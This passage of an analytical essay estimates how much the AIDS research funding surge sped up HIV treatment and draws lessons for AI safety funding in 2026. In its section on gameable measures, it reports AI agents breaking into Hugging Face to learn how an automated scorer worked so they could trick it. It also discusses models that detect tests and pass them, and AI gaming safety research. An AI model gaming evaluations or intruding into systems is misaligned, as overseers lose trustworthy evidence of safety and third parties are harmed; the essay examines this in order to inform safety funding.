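| 0.5 | 3.4 years | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 6.4 years | 3.2 | 1.6 |

This is an illustration, because nobody has measured λ for AIDS research. The closest substitute is the preferred estimate of Azoulay and colleagues, which implies that a 10% rise in funding for an area produces about 4.4% more company patents in it. Setting λ to 0.44 gives a delay of 3.1 years before scaling down, close to the middle row. Other estimates in their paper imply values from about 0.5 to 0.8, and patents are only a rough measure of progress towards a treatment.

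The model also treats money from different years as interchangeable, although a dollar spent in 1995 could hardly have affected a drug approved the following March, and a small grant in 1983 might have mattered a great deal. Leaving out spending from the last few years would shorten the estimated delay. The model also assumes that companies would have invested the same amount with less public science available. If they had invested less, the delay would have been longer.

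With λ between 0.25 and 0.5, the scaled delays range from about six to 20 months. The list of steps gives a range of zero to two years. These results are not fully independent, since the share used in the model came from the list. But the patent studies also suggest that public money helps and that most of its benefit comes slowly. About one year is therefore a reasonable central estimate. For the surge to have saved three years, extra money would have to have been almost as productive as the first money, and public funding would have to have controlled half of the path.

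### What a year was worth

About 345,000 Americans with AIDS had died by the end of 1995, according to *AIDS cases and deaths, by year and age group, through December 1999*. This count is somewhat higher than one based on death certificates because it includes deaths from any cause among people with an AIDS diagnosis. Treatment a year earlier would have come too late for most of the 345,000, but annual deaths were then at their peak. CDC's *HIV Surveillance* reports 50,628 deaths in 1995 and an average of 17,489 a year from 1999 to 2008.

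If the whole fall in deaths had come one year later, deaths in 1996 would have stayed at the 1995 level, deaths in 1997 would have matched the actual figure for 1996, and so on. The extra deaths would total about 33,000, the difference between the peak and the later plateau. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the fall had other causes, including better use of older drugs.

*The Survival Benefits of AIDS Treatment in the United States* (Walensky, Freedberg and colleagues, 2006) estimated how long the drugs postponed death by simulating patients with and without each period's treatments. The combinations of 1996 and 1997, together with drugs to prevent infections, added 7.8 years of life per person. From 1989 to 1992, preventive drugs alone had added about three months. If a one-year delay had taken 7.8 years from each of the 33,000 people, the total loss would have been about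 260,000 years of life. At $100,000 per year of life, a common value in American health economics, that is $26 billion.

Philipson and Jena (2005), in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?*, estimated how long people infected in each year could expect to live, and how much money those people would accept to give up the improvement since 1979. The total came to $398 billion for everyone infected by 2000, and almost $1.4 trillion when people infected later were included. These totals measure the value of the treatments, and only the part that came from getting them sooner can be credited to the surge.

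The yearly figures allow a rough estimate of the value of getting treatment a year sooner. If people infected in each year had received only the gain of those infected a year earlier, the $398 billion would fall by about $48 billion. That $48 billion includes every improvement in survival since 1979. Counting only the improvements from 1994 onwards leaves $12 billion, but this omits people infected earlier who were still alive when the new drugs arrived.

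The table compares these values with half of the research spending from 1982 to 1995, which is what the smaller budget would have saved. Philipson and Jena discounted their figures to 1980, so the spending in those rows is also discounted to 1980. All amounts are in 2000 dollars.

| How the year is valued | Value of one year | Half of research spending | Acceleration needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
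| Deaths and years of life | $26 billion | $6.7 billion | 3 months |
| All survival gains, one year later | $48 billion | $4.8 billion | 5 weeks |
| Gains from 1994 only, one year later | $12 billion | $4.8 billion | 5 months |

If the second half of the budget brought treatment forward by even five months, it was worth its cost on all three measures. This result depends heavily on the value assigned to a year of life, which Philipson and Jena based on average national income, although people with HIV tended to earn less. They also warned that their survival gains are an upper limit on the drugs' effect, because other care improved at the same time. The cost of the drugs has little effect on the result, since they estimated lifetime sales at about 5% of the total value.

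These figures cover only Americans. By the same calculation, if the worldwide fall in AIDS deaths after 2004 had come a year later, about 1.5 million more people would have died by 2025. The surge probably sped up treatment less in other countries than in the United States, because prices and politics determined when most countries got the drugs. But even a tenth of that toll would be 150,000 deaths, several times the American figure.

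### The average dollar and the last dollar

People who defend AIDS research budgets usually cite the average return. When Walensky's results appeared, NIH director Elias Zerhouni noted that the agency had spent $30 billion on HIV since the early 1980s and said the study showed what sustained investment could do (NIH, *AIDS Drugs Have Saved 3 Million Years of Life*, 2006). Dividing the $30 billion by the 3 million years of life saved gives $10,000 per year of life, which is cheap by medical standards.

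That calculation credits NIH with everything the companies did, and it doesn't measure the marginal return, the gain from an extra dollar, which is what matters when Congress decides whether to raise a budget. In the model above, the marginal return equals λ times the average return. With λ at 0.25, the last dollar achieved a quarter as much as the average one, so a year of life cost $40,000 at the margin, even with all the credit going to NIH. That is still a good price, but it would be doubtful if most of the gain were credited to the companies.

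The benefit of extra money also depended on where it went. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine's committee expected faster progress if NIH funded all the highly rated grant applications, though it did not think more money would fix everything wrong with the programme. Extra money for the overstretched ACTG would probably have achieved little.

Activists generally wanted larger budgets as well as better management. Treatment Action Group (2009) asked President Obama for at least five years of 15% increases for NIH, with AIDS, tuberculosis and viral hepatitis research growing at least as fast. Those increases would double the budget in five years, which would raise yearly progress by about 40% if λ were 0.5. The group knew NIH could waste money, having spent years documenting waste in AIDS trials, but it had an obvious interest in the outcome.

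Drug companies' views are harder to find and no less self-interested. Abbott played down NIH's part in ritonavir while defending a price increase. In 2025 Gilead Sciences, which makes Emtriva and Truvada, told Fierce Biotech that patients owe longer lives to a system that includes basic academic research. Philipson and Jena estimate that drug companies keep only about 5% of the value their HIV drugs create. If so, companies will tend to invest too little, and public money can fill part of the gap. Philipson and Jena, however, concluded that companies should earn more.

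Critics of disease-specific funding argue that a budget tied to one disease sends money to whoever campaigns best. By 1990 AIDS research was receiving more than research on stroke or chronic lung disease, both of which killed more people. AIDS warranted a large budget because the infection was spreading and killed people young, but it does not follow that earmarking money for AIDS was the best way to find a treatment.

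The critics have better evidence on that point. The retrovirus research that AIDS scientists relied on came from a cancer programme, and half of the patents that result from NIH grants are for a disease other than the one the grant was for. Scientists could not have known in 1975 which disease their work would help. But general funding would not have put Abbott's chemists to work on HIV in 1988, or set up trials of saquinavir. Funding for a specific disease makes more sense once scientists know roughly what they need to do, as they did for AIDS treatment from about 1986.

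## What the case implies for urgent funding of AI safety

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of its research is on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. Donations to AI safety grew at least as fast in 2026 as federal spending on AIDS research did in the late 1980s. The AIDS record gives some reason to think that such a surge can help, but AI safety lacks several advantages that HIV drug developers had, and it may have much less time.

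People who write about AI safety tend to compare it with the climate movement, nuclear safety or the campaign against slavery. They seldom mention AIDS research, so most of the comparison here is an inference from the records of the two fields.

### How fast the money is growing

The table uses figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), in millions of dollars. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding AI safety projects, updated the bulletin on 1 November 2026 and describes many of the numbers as best guesses.

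| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

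The total more than triples, but this probably overstates the growth. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has set aside its $1 billion for all catastrophic risks, not only those from AI. By November, its public database showed $287 million of grants for the year from the two funds counted in the 2025 figure. Three large grants missing from the database bring that to about $527 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but had not published a list of recipients by November. Its programme also covers defences against biological and cyber attacks. Using these lower figures for the two largest funders gives a 2026 total of about $1.26 billion, or 2.2 times the 2025 total.

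Some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient, for example, supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. Manifund thinks this does not change the overall picture much.

The table leaves out governments and companies. A British government fund for alignment research has raised over £27 million, partly from AI companies, and two American agencies are offering university teams about $1.5 million each. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. The largest omission is probably what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

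Federal spending on AIDS research grew by 130% in FY1986, 78% in FY1987 and 92% in FY1988. AI safety giving grew by 122% in 2026 on the lower figures and 227% on the higher ones. The sums are also similar. The $659 million the government spent on AIDS research in 1988 would be about $1.8 billion today, as consumer prices have risen a little under threefold since then. But AIDS research funding grew at this pace for three years, while AI safety giving has so far done so for one.

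### Does a crowded field waste money?

Many AI safety donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Its members often judge a cause partly by its neglectedness, meaning how few resources it already receives. They reason that funders pick the best projects first, so each further dollar goes to a weaker one. If progress rises with the square root of spending (an exponent of 0.5), then after a budget triples, the next dollar adds 58% as much progress as it would have before. With the lower exponent of 0.25 from the delay model for AIDS, it adds 44% as much.

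The AIDS record only partly fits this. By the same square-root rule, NIH's last dollar in FY1988 should have achieved about 37% as much as its last dollar in FY1985. But some of the weakest grants dated from 1983, when the field was most neglected, and by FY1989 AIDS grants received scores close to those of other research. The grant that probably started Abbott's work on ritonavir came only in FY1988, when AIDS research was no longer neglected.

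A field's neglectedness indicates the value of extra money only if the research opportunities stay the same. In AIDS research, they improved as the budget grew, because scientists sequenced the virus's genes, identified its enzymes and learned which ones it needed. A dollar could therefore achieve more in 1988 than in 1983, even though the field had far more funding.

Crowding did cause some damage, especially in NIAID's overstretched trial network. The arrival of triple therapy also doesn't prove that the last dollars of the funding surge were necessary, since companies paid for most of the drugs' development. And a large budget doesn't guarantee success in a neglected field, since HIV vaccine research eventually got one and still failed to produce an effective vaccine.

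For AI safety, the main evidence is the opinion of grantmakers. An essay in the newsletter The Counterfactual quotes Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving, who wrote that the team had roughly tripled both its staff and its grants in a year while impact per dollar stayed about the same. If he was right, the field was still far from crowded in 2025. But Hazell was judging grants before anyone could see what most of them produced, much as NIH's reviewers did when they scored applications.

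AI safety is also small compared with the industry it is meant to make safe. Private investment in generative AI alone was $33.9 billion in 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), about 60 times what the funders in the table gave in 2025. AIDS researchers did not face this problem, because no investment was going into making the virus more dangerous. If investment in AI increases the hazard, AI safety can become more neglected even as its budget triples.

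### Two HIV programmes to compare with

The AIDS case includes a success and a failure. The table sets AI safety beside both.

| Condition | HIV drugs | HIV vaccines | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier science | Cancer and blood-pressure research | Older vaccine methods, which did not carry over | Much research on building AI, less on controlling it |
| Target | Viral enzymes | No natural immunity to copy | No agreed target |
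| Measure of success | Viral load, after two weeks | Infections, after about three years | Test results, which come quickly but which models can game |
| Company incentives | Large profits from a drug that worked | Weak, because most buyers would be poor | Profits from the systems that need to be safe |
| Affected public | Patients who needed treatment soon | People at risk of infection | Almost everyone, though few give it priority |
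| Room for more money | Little at first, much more by 1988 | Large budgets, no vaccine | Short of experienced researchers and grantmakers |

AI safety looks more like the vaccine programme than the drug programme in its target and measure, but it has a large advantage over both because its experiments are quick. Researchers can copy a model, change one thing and repeat the test within days, without needing patients.

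### No agreed target

Five years after scientists isolated HIV, Merck had shown that disabling a single enzyme stopped the virus from spreading. Alignment researchers have no comparable target. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the dangers may appear only in future systems, so the field gets little feedback on which strategies work. Many of its concepts came from two small institutes, where only a minority of members had a background in technical AI research.

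Researchers also disagree about which approaches deserve money. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a rush into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a model do. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and grantmakers associated with them. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of this work. AIDS researchers also backed many treatments that failed, including soluble CD4 and Compound Q, but they found this out within a few years.

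Activists helped bring money into renewable energy, but Ngo, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, thinks alignment research is much harder to speed up because its metrics are less clear, money is less of a bottleneck and the target moves faster. HIV also changed quickly, but it still needed its protease, which drugs could target. AI companies can replace an entire model, so a safety method that works for one generation may not work for the next.

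### A measure that the subject can game

Viral load made fast progress possible because a drop in it meant that the drug was suppressing the virus. AI models can learn about their tests, whereas HIV could become resistant to a drug but could not learn how the laboratory counted it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an outside investigation by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigation found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

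This problem is worse than the one AIDS researchers had with surrogate endpoints. CD4 counts misled doctors about early AZT, but a larger and longer trial could expose the mistake. More testing does not help in the same way if the model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a new model has an even chance of being unsafe, and that an unsafe model passes any single test half the time. Ten passes in a row then cut the chance that it is unsafe to about 0.1%. Now suppose that one unsafe model in ten detects tests and always passes them. The chance is then about 9% after either ten passes or a thousand.

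To get below 9%, researchers need evidence the model cannot influence, such as a reliable reading of what happens inside it. This is a good reason to fund interpretability despite the disagreement about it. The nearest equivalent in AIDS research is the work that produced the viral load test, which made every later trial more informative.

AIDS researchers could also check their laboratory measures against deaths. For the most serious AI risks, that check would come too late. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, contrasts AI safety with road safety, where campaigners could track road deaths as they moved from seat belts to speed limits. A fall in the risk of extinction cannot be observed.

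### When the companies that pay also build the hazard

Merck could earn money from indinavir only by persuading the FDA and doctors that it worked, whereas an AI company can usually sell a model without proving to a regulator that it is safe. The AI company still has reasons to spend on safety, since customers dislike unreliable products and accidents lead to lawsuits. But it has less reason to pay for exploratory work, because the costs come upfront and rivals share the benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the field probably has too little such research. The same argument supported public funding for HIV drugs.

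Conflicts of interest are more serious in AI than they were in AIDS drug research. A safety finding can embarrass the company that paid for it, and Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what their staff could publish from about 2022. A former OpenAI employee described reviewers who cared more about how a paper would look than about its quality. Drug companies also guarded their data, but they had to show their trial results to the FDA before they could sell a drug.

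Protease inhibitors and AI safety methods also spread differently. Patients wanted protease inhibitors, so doctors prescribed them as soon as they could. If a safety method makes a model slower or less useful, the company that adopts it is worse off, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The Counterfactual therefore calls every technical advance in safety optional until a law requires it. That is somewhat too strong, since companies do adopt methods that improve their products, but a successful research programme could still produce results that nobody uses.

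Independent research may come to depend on AI profits as well. Redwood, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, has a grant of about $36 million from Coefficient. Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for scrutiny just when scrutiny was most needed. If even 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, it would more than double the 2026 total.

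The warning about timing is only partly convincing, because a crash could also slow AI development and give researchers more time. But AI safety funding does depend on AI share prices. AIDS research had no such dependence, because Congress set NIH's budget without regard to the share price of Burroughs Wellcome. A donor whose wealth is in AI shares may also hesitate to fund campaigns for laws that would lower the value of those shares. Some funders have taken precautions. Manifund reports that Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and that Coefficient by default gives its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity.

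### How much money the field can use

The Counterfactual says that a few thousand people work on AI risk and that research could not absorb billions of dollars. It also puts the number of grantmakers at 30 to 60. In 2025 Coefficient had three people investigating $140 million of technical grants, or $47 million each. NIAID's understaffed AIDS division had only $13 million per person to manage in FY1986, or roughly $38 million in today's prices. The comparison is rough because NIAID's contracts needed closer supervision than most donations do. Coefficient has since hired more people and had 43 on its AI grant teams in November 2026.

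Good proposals for small grants seem to outnumber the grants available. In July 2026 an initiative called grantmaking.ai divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications, although its reviewers had endorsed 91. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. Applications to MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. NIH's AIDS programme reached a similar point around 1988. But new applicants lack research experience, and a young field has few people to supervise them.

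Coefficient's largest grants are more like NIH's spending in 1986, when it relied on contracts to commit money quickly. A single grant of $160 million, to an organisation called Resolution, makes up about 30% of Coefficient's known giving for 2026. Large grants let a small staff commit a lot of money, but they also make the outcome depend more on a few decisions being right.

AI safety experiments on large models need a great deal of computing power, which funders can buy without waiting for new researchers to be trained. Funders of virology had no equivalent option. How much this helps depends on whether researchers lack computing power or ideas worth testing.

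### If the deadline is nearer

About ten years passed between the start of the surge in AIDS funding and triple therapy. Some researchers expect AI to surpass people at most tasks well within ten years. If such AI could cause irreversible harm, safety research that finished after it arrived would be of little use. With AIDS, a year's delay meant many more deaths, but late treatment could still save people who had survived until then and people infected afterwards.

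Some parts of AIDS research produced results far sooner than others. The table shows how long several steps took. It also shows the chance that work taking equally long would finish before a deadline that has a 10% or 20% chance of arriving each year. The 10% and 20% figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Step in the AIDS record | Time taken | In time at 10% a year | In time at 20% a year |
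|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of reverse transcriptase to first HIV drug | 17 years | 17% | 2% |
| Start of the surge to triple therapy | 10 years | 35% | 11% |
| Abbott's grant to approval of ritonavir | 7½ years | 46% | 19% |
| First NIH test of AZT to approval | 25 months | 80% | 63% |
| Viral turnover experiments to first potent drugs | 14 months | 88% | 77% |
| Fauci's support for parallel track to its launch | 3 months | 97% | 95% |

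The faster steps used things that already existed. A company already had AZT, ritonavir was in trials when Ho measured its effect, and parallel track changed who could receive a drug without requiring a new one. If the deadline is near, the equivalents in AI safety would be better tests for current models, wider use of known precautions and changes to rules. Basic research loses most of its value if the deadline is close, but it should still receive some funding because nobody knows the date and because slower work made the faster steps possible in the AIDS case.

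With a deadline, the benefit of saving a year also depends on how long the programme is. If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year, cutting a ten-year programme to nine years raises the chance of finishing in time by 4 percentage points, while cutting a three-year programme to two raises it by 8. If the AIDS surge saved about a year, a surge in AI safety funding with the same effect would make a modest difference to a long programme and a larger one to work already close to finished.

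Governments and companies can also postpone the deadline for AI safety research, which was never possible with HIV. A law or treaty that delayed the most dangerous AI systems by a year would give researchers as much extra time as the entire surge in AIDS funding probably saved. This strengthens the case for spending part of the AI safety money on policy.

AI could itself shorten the research. If AI can do a share p of the work k times as fast, a ten-year programme would take

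10 × (1 − p + p ÷ k) years.

If AI made half the work in a ten-year programme ten times faster, the programme would still take 5.5 years, compared with 1.9 years if AI sped up 90% of the work by the same factor. Much of the AIDS timetable was hard to compress because researchers had to wait for trial patients to improve or fall ill. AI safety research doesn't involve that wait, so AI could plausibly speed up more of it.

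But the same tools speed up the development of more powerful AI. If safety research and AI development both went ten times as fast, people would have much less time for work that still moved at ordinary speed, such as hiring staff or passing laws. People would also have to check the safety research done by AI, because a model that games its tests might also game its research. Whether AI assistance helps safety overall therefore depends partly on solving the measurement problem first.

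### Spending now or building capacity first

*The Counterfactual* makes the boldest case for speed. It proposes spending billions of dollars on media campaigns and political organising, arguing that advertisers, film studios and lobbyists can already use such sums. Obama's 2012 re-election campaign spent $1.1 billion. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while one safety group, the CAIS Action Fund, spent $310,000. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives a related reason, arguing that good safety practices already exist but governments and companies fail to apply them.

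Early results are mixed. A documentary called *The AI Doc* earned about $713,000 in American cinemas, or roughly 64,000 tickets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel, but 1.6 million for one that it paid an established YouTube creator to make. Campaigns can reach a large audience by paying people who already have one, but view counts don't measure whether viewers then vote differently or call their representatives.

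There may also be a limit to how much money political advocacy groups can use well. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in Washington, most with similar tactics and strong incentives to protect their position. Most new money would go through these groups, much as NIH's trial money went through one overstretched network.

The argument for building capacity first is based on what happened at NIH, where budgets grew faster than the staff who had to manage them. Whether building first gets more work done depends on how much time is left. Suppose a field has T years until its deadline. It can work at its present rate throughout, or spend one year doubling its capacity and then work twice as fast. Building first produces as much work as 2(T − 1) years at the present rate, which is more than T if the deadline is over two years away. If doubling takes two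 years, the deadline must be over four years away. AIDS research began to attract large numbers of new proposals about two years after its first big budget increases.

In practice, a funder can do both, and some capacity takes little time to build. The Counterfactual itself calls for more training for grantmakers and for salaries of $500,000 to $1 million to recruit senior researchers from AI companies. Those salaries are of the same order as Myers's estimate of the cost of moving an NIH-funded scientist between topics. Several funders have also shortened their procedures. BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in five days on average, whereas NIH took nine months or more in the 1980s.

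Fast funding can also cause problems. The chief executive of the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds said the 2026 round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some of its own evaluators, and the fund withdrew one recommendation within days of announcing it. These problems are small next to NIH's twelve overlapping trial networks, but they suggest that quick grants work best when they are small enough that mistakes do little harm.

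### The dispute over a mass movement

People with AIDS pressed for research because their lives depended on it. The University of Michigan's Ford School treats their experience of the disease as a form of expertise and suggests that institutions gain legitimacy by including it. AI safety has no group quite like this. In a Yale poll in spring 2026, voters put AI near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24%, compared with 84% for the cost of living. People who have lost work to AI, or whose images have been faked with it, know a great deal about those harms, but this does not make them experts on how a future system might escape control.

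AI protests have been small. About two dozen people demonstrated outside a technology conference in September 2026 (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*), whereas more than a thousand gathered outside the FDA in 1988, nineteen months after ACT UP was founded. But the base may be widening. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for a protest on 20 October 2026, including a nurses' union, climate groups and the Women's March. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported calls for Congress to regulate AI at one of the rallies.

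Supporters of a public movement for AI safety argue that expert advice has failed to overcome industry opposition. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* cites a fairly mild California bill that AI companies opposed and the governor vetoed in 2024. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a coalition built around jobs, children, surveillance and data centres, because people already worry about these issues. It cites a 2025 poll in which extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

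Leicht thinks such a coalition would do more harm than good. The right policies keep changing with the technology, and a movement struggles to drop a demand its members joined to support. With no visible measure of progress, the movement could drift towards whichever grievance is most popular. Organised campaigns might also make real public concern look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks this was partly because they believed opposition to the ban was genuine.

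ACT UP's history supports both sides. Its members changed their demands when the main obstacle moved from the FDA to NIH, because some of them had learned the science. But by 1994 former allies were attacking each other over saquinavir. Everyone could also see whether new drugs were reaching patients and whether fewer people were dying, and Leicht says AI safety lacks this kind of feedback.

Violence is a further risk. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man police arrested had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group that condemned the attack. Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a radical wing can draw attention to a cause or tarnish all of it. ACT UP often broke the law but remained non-violent.

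A movement may also take too long. Transformer notes that British abolitionists needed two decades to end the slave trade, which would be too slow for anyone who expects very powerful AI soon. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* replies that if time is that short, research and policy are almost equally hopeless, and that forecasts are uncertain enough to justify some spending on activism. A better reply is that parallel track began only 30 months after ACT UP was founded, though few movements start with members who have so strong a reason to hurry.

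The AIDS comparison is least encouraging about opponents. ACT UP's clearest successes were changes to rules, and AI safety also most needs a movement to change rules, since it already has donors. But when activists asked the FDA to approve drugs faster, drug companies and conservative politicians wanted much the same thing. AI safety campaigners mostly want to slow or restrict companies, which can fund opposition. One pro-industry network of political action committees claims to have raised $140 million.
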